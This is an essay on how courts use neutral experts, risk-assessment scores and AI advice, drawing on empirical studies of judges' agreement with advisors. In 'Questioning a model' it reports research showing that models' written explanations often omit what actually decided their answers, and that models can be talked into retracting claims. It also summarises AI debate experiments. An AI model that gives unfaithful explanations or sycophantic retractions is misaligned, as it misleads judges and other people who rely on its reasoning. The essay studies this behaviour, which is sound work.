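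The result assumes that the investigators care only about money, that nobody can forge or hide evidence, and that the two kinds of evidence are equally likely and independent. Most importantly, it assumes that pay depends on the decision. Real court-appointed experts normally charge for their time whatever the outcome, so they have no fee to protect by stopping early. They also have no financial reason to search harder than the judge can verify, so courts rely on their conscience and reputation for any effort beyond that. Paying for information may not remove the advocates' advantage. *Partisan Advocates* extended the model to contracts that also reward the information provided, and still found that partisan investigators cost less to hire than impartial ones.

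The least realistic assumption for a courtroom is that nobody can forge evidence, and *Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification* drops it. In that model, a partisan expert who has no good evidence produces bad evidence, so the two experts always contradict each other. The judge still receives whatever good evidence is available, but sometimes mistakes it for bad evidence. Many judges appointed experts in cases like this. A neutral expert may therefore be most useful for judging evidence that the parties have already found.

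Beniers and colleagues also examined whether advocates should search at the same time or in turn. If both search over a longer period and one finds evidence early, the other may give up unless the court also pays advocates when the award is unchanged, which makes both advocates more expensive. Letting one side search first and the other respond avoids much of that cost but takes longer. A right to reply to an expert's report has the same advantage, since the party already knows what it has to answer.

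Real litigants also have unequal resources. Callister, Granato and Pang argue that defendants in securities cases and class actions have structural reasons to spend more on experts than plaintiffs do, and that courts should therefore appoint experts more readily. In the numerical example, if one advocate can't afford the $6,000 search, the judge gets evidence from only one side.

Software could make it matter less whether a court uses one investigator or two. The payments in the table are proportional to the cost of a search. If software cut that cost from $6,000 to $60, the neutral investigator would cost $360 and the advocates $120, and few courts would care about the difference. That saving applies to reading documents, but not to tests on a building site.

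### A score the defendant could not inspect

The leading American case on challenging software's advice is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a report in which the risk assessment tool COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its measures. The judge mentioned the assessment when sending him to prison.

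The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis could see the information the tool used about him and the scores it produced, but not how much each answer counted. His expert later testified that the court did not know how the tool compared him with other offenders.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his answers and the public records for mistakes, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. The court said that a score may not determine a sentence. It also ordered future reports to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than it should.

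Checking the inputs would reveal a conviction entered twice, but it would not show whether the score gave a conviction too much weight. Later judges got a warning to be cautious but no estimate of how far a particular score might be wrong. Like the Mantovanellis, Loomis could comment on the result but had little means of testing how the advisor had reached it.

The court could have learned more without making the formula public if the company had rerun the assessment, changing one answer at a time. If Loomis's risk level had dropped when the company entered a different age, his lawyer could have argued that the score mostly reflected his age. To check whether the tool predicts reoffending accurately, the defense would still need records of how earlier offenders with similar scores had behaved.

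### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

US federal courts have considered a new rule, Rule 707, for parties that offer AI output as evidence. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* gives the version published for comment in August 2025, which covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party presents without an expert. The output would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards for expert testimony if the same opinion from a person would count as such testimony.

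*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains why the ordinary safeguards may not be enough. Courts normally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement, and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined" at all. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover a witness who runs a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. In an abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

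The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings on the proposal and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, as Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

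In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and redrafted it to apply only to artificial intelligence. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, which would give the other side a person to question. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof of reliability. The party offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

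LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee planned to discuss whether the rule was needed at an October symposium. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. They could still revive it, but Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Ontario may act sooner. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported in November that a committee there expected to produce the text of its civil rules that month.

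Rule 707 applies to evidence that a party offers, so it would not cover a judge's own AI advisor. It would also have done little for a federal defendant in Loomis's position, since most federal evidence rules do not apply at sentencing. A party to a federal case could therefore get notice and an expert to question if its opponent used a model, but not if the judge used the same one.

### Questioning a model

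A lawyer can test a model in ways that no human expert would tolerate, most simply by asking the same question many times. If the answers differ, the judge should not rely on any one of them, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest. The model may also make the same mistake every time, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct.

Changing one fact and running the model again reveals more. Suppose a model advises that a fall at work caused a man's back injury. His employer's lawyer could add a medical record showing that he complained of back pain a month before the fall. If the answer and the model's confidence stay the same, the model may be ignoring a fact that should matter. The man's own lawyer could change the man's name or nationality, which should make no difference. Each change needs several runs, or the lawyer could mistake random variation for an effect. The test works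 badly when facts depend on each other. For example, if a lawyer makes the man twenty years younger but leaves his thirty years of employment in the file, the file no longer describes a possible person.

A lawyer can also put the question to models from other companies. Disagreement gives the judge a reason to look harder, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may have learned the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement among three models may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among three experts who reached their opinions independently.

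Asking the model to explain itself is the closest equivalent to cross-examination and the least reliable of these tests. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Later models may do better, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

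If a model followed a hint in the judge's request, its memo could likewise contain respectable legal reasons for the conclusion. A lawyer who asked the model to explain its conclusion would probably get the same reasons again, and would learn more by rerunning the request without the hint. Human experts can also misunderstand their own motives, but lawyers can't run this test on them.

Getting a model to back down also proves little, given the sycophancy Fanous and colleagues measured. A lawyer who gets a model to retract a claim should have to show that it doesn't retract as readily when the objection is nonsense.

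### One AI advisor or two opposed ones

AI researchers have tested Dewatripont and Tirole's idea in a different form. They give a question to a judge who knows less than the advisors, and compare using one AI advisor (called consultancy) with using two that argue for opposite answers (called debate).

The early results favored debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Debate beat a single consultant on all of them when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer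 at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise that comparison gave mixed results.

Comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it should, because a consultant is assigned its side at random and so argues for the wrong answer half the time. That is closer to hiring one side's lawyer than to appointing a neutral expert. A court choosing between one AI advisor and two would want to know how debate compares with a single advisor that is trying to give the right answer.

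Later experiments came closer to the situation of a human judge who already has opinions. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or skeptical views to assess claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% overall compared with a single advisor. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views but about 5% for skeptics, who most needed to change their minds.

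Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, found less encouraging results. They told participants that a model was usually but not always right, which is roughly what a judge knows about a commercial tool. The methods they tested for helping people check the model's answers had no overall advantage. In one of their two studies, showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the other, participants became more confident in the model's answers after searching online, even wrong ones.

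These experiments used short questions with known answers. Most lawsuits already have two sides arguing before a judge, so adding two AI advocates to a case with well-funded lawyers might mostly repeat their arguments. They could add more when one party has no expert, because a model could set out the technical objections an expert might have raised, and the other side could answer them. But the model could not examine a patient or inspect a machine, so the poorer party might still lack the evidence it needed to win.

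## How often judges and juries follow neutral human advisors

Cecil and Willging asked American judges how their cases with a court-appointed expert had ended, and almost every outcome matched the expert's advice. The committee behind Rule 706 had warned that such experts acquire an "aura of infallibility to which they are not entitled", which could explain the agreement. But an outcome could also match the advice because the expert was right, or because the judge would have decided the same way alone.

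### Outcomes in the American cases

Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue was resolved consistently with the expert's advice or testimony, and received 58 answers. The outcome was consistent in 51 cases, seven of them jury trials, and inconsistent in two. Two other judges said the expert had given no advice and had only explained the technical issues and the testimony of the parties' experts. The remaining three had combined the expert's information with other information to reach a result.

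Both decisions that did not match the expert's advice came from trials without a jury, and both judges decided on legal grounds that did not depend on the technical issues. One judge was deciding on a remedy and still found the expert's analysis of an alternative useful. The other ruled that the plaintiff had not met the burden of proof.

Of the 51 judges who reported a match, 21 volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the main one. Seven of those 21 cases settled after the expert reported, so nobody ruled on the issue. In the other 14, the report helped the judge understand and weigh the parties' evidence. Three of these judges had doubted one side's expert until the court's expert confirmed the testimony. One bankruptcy case counts as a match even though the parties altered and added to the expert's outline of a plan for restructuring a business before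 the judge adopted it.

Other judges seem to have trusted the expert personally as much as the report. One called the expert "probably the most wonderful man I ever met". Another gave more credence to the court's expert and to whichever of the parties' experts the court's expert agreed with.

### What juries do with the court's expert

The judges described twelve jury trials with a court-appointed expert and thought the expert's testimony had dominated in nine of them. In one case, a physician examined a large number of workers who claimed their working conditions had harmed them. The jury followed the physician's finding on every worker, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the defendant.

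Judge Carl Rubin, who routinely appointed medical experts in asbestos cases, later published a count showing that juries agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16 cases about whether the plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease. If each jury had been equally likely to decide either way regardless of the expert's opinion, 13 or more would agree with the expert only about 1% of the time. But the expert may have been right in most of the 13 cases, and the other three juries rejected the expert's opinion.

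Experiments can separate the effect of an expert's status from the strength of the evidence, because researchers can keep the case the same and change only who appointed the expert. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a videotaped reenactment of a rape trial, and most of them then deliberated as jurors. Across versions of the trial, the expert testified about rape trauma syndrome or a polygraph test, appeared for a party or for the court, and gave one-sided or balanced testimony. A control group heard no expert.

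The mock jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than a party's expert, but when they deliberated, they responded less to the content of the court expert's testimony. They may have examined the neutral expert's statements less closely.

Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, got a different result with a civil case about injuries from a car accident. Some mock jurors heard only the two sides' medical experts, while others also heard one appointed by the court. Those who heard the court's expert sided with that expert in every version except the one where the expert favored a corporate defendant. Cooper and Hall interpreted this as a mental shortcut, judging a message by who delivers it. The exception suggests that another shortcut, perhaps suspicion of corporations, can be stronger.

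Cooper and Hall's design is closer to the trials Cecil and Willging heard about, in which the court's expert usually agreed with one party's expert against the other. Cecil and Willging knew of Brekke's experiment and said it made them wary of overstating their own findings. Neutral experts may gain influence by breaking a tie between the parties' experts. That explanation fits both experiments, but they do not establish it because they used different crimes, injuries and kinds of expertise.

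What people learn about an expert can affect whether they agree with the expert, even when nobody mentions neutrality. In one experiment in *You Understand, So I Understand*, most of the 396 participants disagreed with an evaluator about whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Participants agreed more often when they learned that the evaluator understood how the scientific information worked.

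Rule 706 lets the judge decide whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. In six of the seven jury trials that Cecil and Willging examined closely, the jury knew. In one, the party that the report favored had the appointment order read aloud and questioned the expert about neutrality and pay. Two judges told jurors not to give the expert extra weight because of the appointment. Two others said they would forbid the lawyers to mention the appointment. Such a ban would remove one reason for jurors to defer to the expert, but it would also withhold relevant information, since it is reasonable to put some trust in a witness whom neither side hired.

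### Why agreement is not deference

Deference means following advice because of who gave it, not because one has checked it or would have decided the same way. The difference matters legally because the US Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure, and a judge who lets an outside expert exercise too much of it abdicates that role (Hess 2001, *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*).

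Suppose a judge defers in a share *d* of cases. In the rest, the judge thinks the question through and agrees with the expert with probability *p*. The agreement rate, meaning the share of cases in which the decision matches the advice, is then

*A* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

which gives *d* = (*A* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Leaving out the five answers that were neither a match nor a mismatch, the agreement rate in the American cases was 51 out of 53, or about 96%. The share of deference behind that figure depends almost entirely on *p*, which nobody measured.

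| Chance that a judge who does not defer agrees with the expert (*p*) | Share of cases in which the judge defers (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 |

A *p* of 0.5 would suit a judge who could only guess at a yes-or-no question, and 0.9 would suit one who can follow the expert's reasoning and usually finds it persuasive. Agreement through persuasion counts toward *p* because a judge who has checked the reasoning and accepts it is not deferring.

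The estimates are also sensitive to single outcomes. If one more of the 53 outcomes had gone against the expert, the estimate for *p* = 0.9 would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.43. The same arithmetic applies to any advisor, including a risk assessment tool or a regulator's advisory committee.

The accounts of the 21 judges who played down the expert's role narrow the range somewhat. If none of their cases involved deference, at most 30 of the 53 did, so *d* is at most about 0.57 and *p* is at least 0.91. But those judges had reason to emphasize their own independence, and seven of their cases had settled. On the other hand, they volunteered the information, and some of the other 30 might have said the same if the interviewers had asked.

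In Brazil, patients sue the public health system for treatment, and judges can consult neutral technical notes before deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. *Impact evaluation of technical notes issued by NATJUS on healthcare judicialization* compared 225 decisions with the notes and found that they agreed in 75.6% of cases. Judges ruled for the patient in 115 of the 132 cases (87%) where the note favored the patient, and in 38 of the 93 (41%) where it favored the health system.

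The gap between the two rates, 46 percentage points, is better read as a ceiling on how often judges deferred, and it is much lower than the agreement rate. It would equal the deferral rate if judges who did not defer granted the same share of requests whatever the note advised. But judges can sometimes see for themselves that a request is strong, and those requests are more likely to get a favorable note, so some of the gap reflects the judges' own assessments.

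Judges in the Brazilian study also agreed more often with notes from the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, which wrote over half of all the notes, than with notes from other institutions (82.1% against 67.6%). They may have been deferring to a respected hospital, but the hospital might equally have written better notes or received clearer cases.

### Which cases get an expert

American judges mostly appointed experts when the parties' own evidence was missing or contradictory, which helps explain why the expert's opinion prevailed. If a judge had no other credible evidence on the technical question, the court's expert was bound to influence the decision. Cecil and Willging remarked that if the parties' experts had been equally persuasive, a court's expert who failed to sway the decision would make one wonder why the judge had needed an expert.

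The influence is still real despite this selection. Selection may even push *p* towards 0.5, because the judge had little else to go on in these cases. The American judge Learned Hand described the difficulty in 1901, arguing, in Hess's summary, that a layman who lacks technical knowledge is not competent to decide which of two conflicting experts is right. But because of selection, the 96% cannot be assumed to hold for a court that routinely consults an expert.

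*Medical Liability*, a review of a year of malpractice judgments from the Civil Court of Rome, found that judges had ordered an expert report in 260 of 280 cases. They accepted the expert's conclusions in 241 of the 260 (92.7%), accepted them partly in 3.5% and rejected them in 3.8%. Judges ordered reports in nearly every case, so the high acceptance rate cannot be explained by their consulting experts only in rare cases where they badly needed help. It also cannot be explained by the cases all ending the same way, since the court found malpractice in 144 of the 280 judgments and excluded liability in 128.

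Agreement could still be high because malpractice cases nearly always depend on medicine, and a judge who disagrees with the expert has to justify it. *Out-of-Court Expert Reports*, from World Law Group, a network of law firms, describes a system in which a judge may depart from a court-ordered report but must give specific grounds. In practice, judges rarely depart from the report. A judge who is unsure about the medicine will find it easier to agree than to explain a disagreement.

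### When neutral evaluators disagree

A single neutral expert gives the judge only one opinion to accept or reject. Some American courts have two or three examiners evaluate the same defendant independently, and these cases show how judges behave when neutral advisors disagree. The examiners often assess whether the defendant is competent to stand trial, meaning able to understand the proceedings and work with a lawyer.

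*Court-Ordered Evaluations From a Mental Health Court* (2018) brings together several of these studies. In Akron, Ohio, a court for defendants with mental illness received one competence report per case and agreed with the evaluator in all 80 completed reports. A similar court in Indianapolis used two evaluators. Its judge agreed in all 26 cases in which both thought the defendant competent, and in 40 of the 45 in which both thought the defendant incompetent. When the evaluators disagreed, the judge found the defendant competent 52% of the time. *Fitness to stand trial* reports that assessors in New Zealand disagreed about fitness in only eight of 415 cases, and that the courts split evenly in the six with known outcomes.

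The best evidence comes from Hawaii, where courts appoint three evaluators in felony cases. One works for the state's Department of Health, two are independent, and none works for the prosecution or the defense. Neil Gowensmith, a former head of the state's forensic services, studied their reports with Murrie and Boccaccini, who had run the experiment on experts hired by opposite sides. *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (The Jury Expert, 2013) gives their results for three questions. The figures for how often judges followed the evaluators come from *Court-Ordered Evaluations From a Mental Health Court* and, for sanity, from *How reliable are forensic evaluations of legal sanity?*.

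| Question | Cases | Evaluators unanimous | What judges did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the defendant competent to stand trial? | 241 | 71% at the first evaluation, 61% at later ones | Agreed with 97% of unanimous opinions that the defendant was competent and 100% that the defendant was not; followed the majority in 78% of split cases |
| Was the defendant sane at the time of the crime? | 161 | 55% | Followed the majority in 91% of cases |
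| Is a patient acquitted as insane ready for release? | 62 | 53% | Overruled the majority more often than on the other two questions |

Judges followed the evaluators less often when the evaluators disagreed, using the disagreement to decide how far to trust the advice. In split competence cases, they followed the majority 78% of the time, whereas judges who deferred automatically would have followed it every time.

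Judges also departed most from the evaluators' advice on the question that the evaluators understood least well. The legal test for release was whether the patient could "be safely managed in the community", with no further guidance. When 46 certified evaluators ranked 21 factors that might matter, past violence was the only one that more than half of them endorsed. They were almost evenly divided about what the test meant, so a judge has less reason to assume that an evaluator knows better on that question.

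Neutral evaluators disagree even about matters within their own field. The three in Hawaii agreed about sanity in 55% of cases, modestly better than the 31% expected by chance. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) describes another set of 150 Hawaiian reports, in which all three evaluators agreed in only 46% of cases. It also cites studies in which agreement was about 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

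A court that appoints only one evaluator never learns about these disagreements. When three evaluators split two to one, an evaluator picked at random has a one in three chance of being the dissenter. If Hawaii had used a single evaluator and judges had always followed that person, as the court in Akron did, the agreement rate would have been 100%, even though the judges would have gone against the majority of a three-person panel in about 10% of competence cases and 15% of sanity cases.

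Adding evaluators reveals disagreement only if they work separately. At a New York City court clinic in 1996, two evaluators reported on each of 188 defendants and differed about competence only once, but they commonly evaluated defendants together. In Utah, by comparison, pairs of evaluators agreed in 82% of 50 cases. In an older New York study, psychiatrists interviewed defendants separately and still disagreed in just 3% of cases. However, about a quarter of that clinic's defendants had gone to a hospital for further evaluation because the first psychiatrist could not reach a clear opinion, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

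### The direction of judges' departures

When judges in Hawaii overruled the evaluators, they tended to lean one way on each question. They usually found defendants incompetent to stand trial, apparently because they were reluctant to try someone while any evaluator had doubts. They usually found defendants sane, and a judge found a defendant insane against the majority of evaluators in only one of 91 cases. When the question was release, they kept patients in the hospital. A judge can accept an evaluator's full account of a patient's illness and still want more certainty before releasing the patient.

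The direction in which judges overrule their advisors depends on which mistake each court considers worse. The judge in Indianapolis overruled a joint opinion five times, each time to find a defendant competent. Defendants had to be competent to take part in that court's treatment program, so the judge may have seen wrongly finding someone incompetent as the worse mistake. Brazilian judges overruled the technical notes more than twice as often to grant treatment as to refuse it.

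England's Court of Protection decides whether people have the mental capacity to make particular decisions for themselves, such as where to live. *Taking capacity seriously?* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) examined 40 published disputes from the court's first ten years. In 20 of them, the independent experts agreed with each other and with the professionals caring for the person. The judge followed them in 16 and found in the other four that the person did have capacity. English law presumes capacity until someone proves otherwise, so these judges too departed from the experts in the direction the law favors.

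In three of the four departures, the judge had heard directly from the person. One concerned a young woman with a learning disability and autism. Mr Justice Cobb read the expert reports several times and noticed that the answers cited as signs of incapacity "could just as easily have shown merely naivety, immaturity, diffidence, or embarrassment". He then heard her give evidence and decided that she had capacity. He had a way to check the expert's conclusion for himself, which the judges in many American technical cases lacked.

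Hearing from the person had no clear effect on the outcome, though. Judges found capacity in 6 of the 12 cases in which the person spoke to them and in 7 of the 23 in which the person did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 80% agreement rate comes from published disputes, most of them before senior judges. The rate in routine cases in the same court may be quite different.

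### When following the expert is right

These agreement rates don't measure whether the decisions were correct. Usually no later event can show whether a ruling on competence or sanity was right, but researchers can see what happens to patients released from a hospital.

The Hawaiian courts released 43 of the 62 patients who asked for it, and the researchers followed them for up to three years. Among patients whom all three evaluators had considered ready, 34.5% (about 10 of 29) returned to a hospital, which is close to the usual rate for such patients. Among those on whom the evaluators had disagreed, 71.4% (about 10 of 14) returned. With so few patients, the true difference could be considerably smaller. A return to the hospital also doesn't mean that the patient hurt anyone or that release was a mistake.

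Even so, the result suggests that a judge who follows a unanimous panel and hesitates over a divided one is responding to something real about the patient. The judge could seem deferential in the first case and independent in the second while applying the same rule in both. A judge with only one report in favor of release could not apply that rule, because a single report doesn't show whether three evaluators would have agreed.

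## How far judges follow algorithms and AI

Nobody knows how often the judges in Cecil and Willging's study would have reached the same conclusion without the expert, because a court can't both appoint and not appoint an expert in the same case. A court can measure this for software, such as a risk assessment tool, by running it in every case but showing the judge the result in only half of them, chosen at random. The other half shows how often judges agree with the tool without seeing its result.

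Judges can misuse an algorithm by accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Psychologists call the first error automation bias when it comes from trusting the machine too much. How often judges agree with the algorithm is not enough to tell these errors apart, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### A randomized trial of a bail score

The first randomized field trial of a risk assessment tool's effect on judicial decisions ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner decided whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. In half of the hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of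 committing a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below come from the counts in an earlier version of the paper.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 hearings) | Recommendation shown (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
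| Commissioner required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Commissioner chose a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Commissioner required cash bail, all hearings | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the commissioners did not see the recommendation, their decisions matched it in 70% of hearings, and seeing it raised that share by only 5.6 percentage points. With *p* measured at 0.699, the formula used earlier for human experts gives a *d* of about 0.19, meaning that the recommendation changed a net fifth or so of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 6% and 32%. Some of these changes may reflect persuasion, if the score drew attention to something in the person's record.

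The commissioners required cash bail about equally often in both halves of the trial, so the tool had more effect on who had to pay than on how many people did. To find out whether those changes were improvements, the researchers had to deal with missing data, because when a commissioner requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. If fewer people in one half receive a signature bond and then commit a crime, the commissioners there must have required bail from more of the people who would have committed one. The same reasoning applies to people who would not have committed a crime. The researchers could therefore compare the error rates in the two halves without knowing the full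 rate in either.

The study found that the recommendation made no significant difference to the commissioners' accuracy, either overall or for men, women, white people or nonwhite people separately.

Following the tool every time would probably have made matters worse. It recommended cash bail in 36% of hearings, and it did so more often than the commissioners did for people who would not have committed a new crime. If an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a crime, the commissioners alone did better than the tool alone. At lower ratios, down to one hundredth, the data did not show that either did better.

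The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to make the bail decisions. It too was harsher than the commissioners and ordered unnecessary bail more often. Newer models may do better, but any model given only these inputs lacks the information a commissioner learns at the hearing.

### Why outcomes did not change

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final results. The tool had its clearest effect on people it rated as risky. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

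Yet 28% of people in the half with the score committed a new crime while their case was pending, compared with 27% in the other half. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail may have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to pay. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes, however closely the commissioners followed it.

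Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before these results appeared in the final report.

### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, but judges had different goals. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but also systematically departed from its recommendations. The study detected no improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

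In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on judges and risk assessment tools. They report that a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended. Race also predicted departures from the tool's recommendations, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences.

Judges can have good reason to depart from a risk score. Young people reoffend more often, so risk scores rate them as higher risk. A judge may still give a young offender a shorter sentence, because sentencing also depends on blame and the judge may consider a young person less to blame. The racial pattern is harder to defend and may reflect the judges' own bias.

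Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges could see dangers that the score left out. Unlike the Dane County study, this one had no random assignment, so other changes in Virginia's courts could have affected the results.

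The tool's influence in Virginia declined over time, whereas many critics expect judges to come to rely on a tool as they get used to it.

### How a recommendation differs from a score

An algorithm can give a judge only a score for how risky someone is, or it can also recommend what to do. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies the recommendation separately, which was possible because Kentucky introduced the two at different times. Judges there already saw a risk score for each case, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations when the score was below a fixed cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help*, a newsletter summary of the research (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023).

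Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. People just below the cut-off were about as risky as those just above it, so if judges became more lenient only towards those below it, the recommendation was probably the reason.

Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. If someone commits a crime after release, the judge can say that the official guidance favored releasing them. The recommendation therefore changes the judge's incentives even when it adds no information about the defendant.

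In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

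Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The average effects in Dane County and Virginia are consistent with this conclusion. But in Kentucky, a recommendation strongly influenced decisions in close cases, where neither answer is clearly better and judges have the most reason to want protection from blame. A court that looked only at the average effect could miss this influence.

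### Rejecting the right advice

The best evidence suggests that judges often reject algorithms' advice when they should have followed it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges with an algorithm in the cases where the judges overrode it. The cases came from a US city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could compare judges with similar groups of defendants.

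Of the 62 judges in the sample, 90% did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, but they were only about six judges.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release defendants whose files described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

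A 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues helps explain how overrides go wrong. They trained an algorithm on bail decisions and found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Following the algorithm could have reduced pretrial crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. A judge who overrides a tool because the charge looks serious or trivial may therefore do so in the very cases where the tool is most useful.

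### How a better tool can leave decisions no better

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, one of them right. The judge alone would get 700 right, and the tool alone would get 800 right. Both would be right in 600 cases and both wrong in 100. Only the tool would be right in 200 cases, and only the judge in the remaining 100.

The tool can change the outcome only in the 300 cases where it and the judge disagree. If the judge follows it in 120 of those, its overall effect depends on which 120 they are.

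| How well the judge chooses when to follow the tool | Right advice accepted (of 200) | Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 120 | 0 | 820 |
| At random | 80 | 40 | 740 |
| Badly | 60 | 60 | 700 |

A judge who is good at choosing when to follow the tool outperforms it, as a few of the bail judges did. One who chooses badly accepts wrong advice 60 times and rejects right advice 140 times, and gets 700 cases right, the same number as without the tool. All three judges agree with the tool in 82% of cases, so a court that tracked only the agreement rate could not tell them apart.

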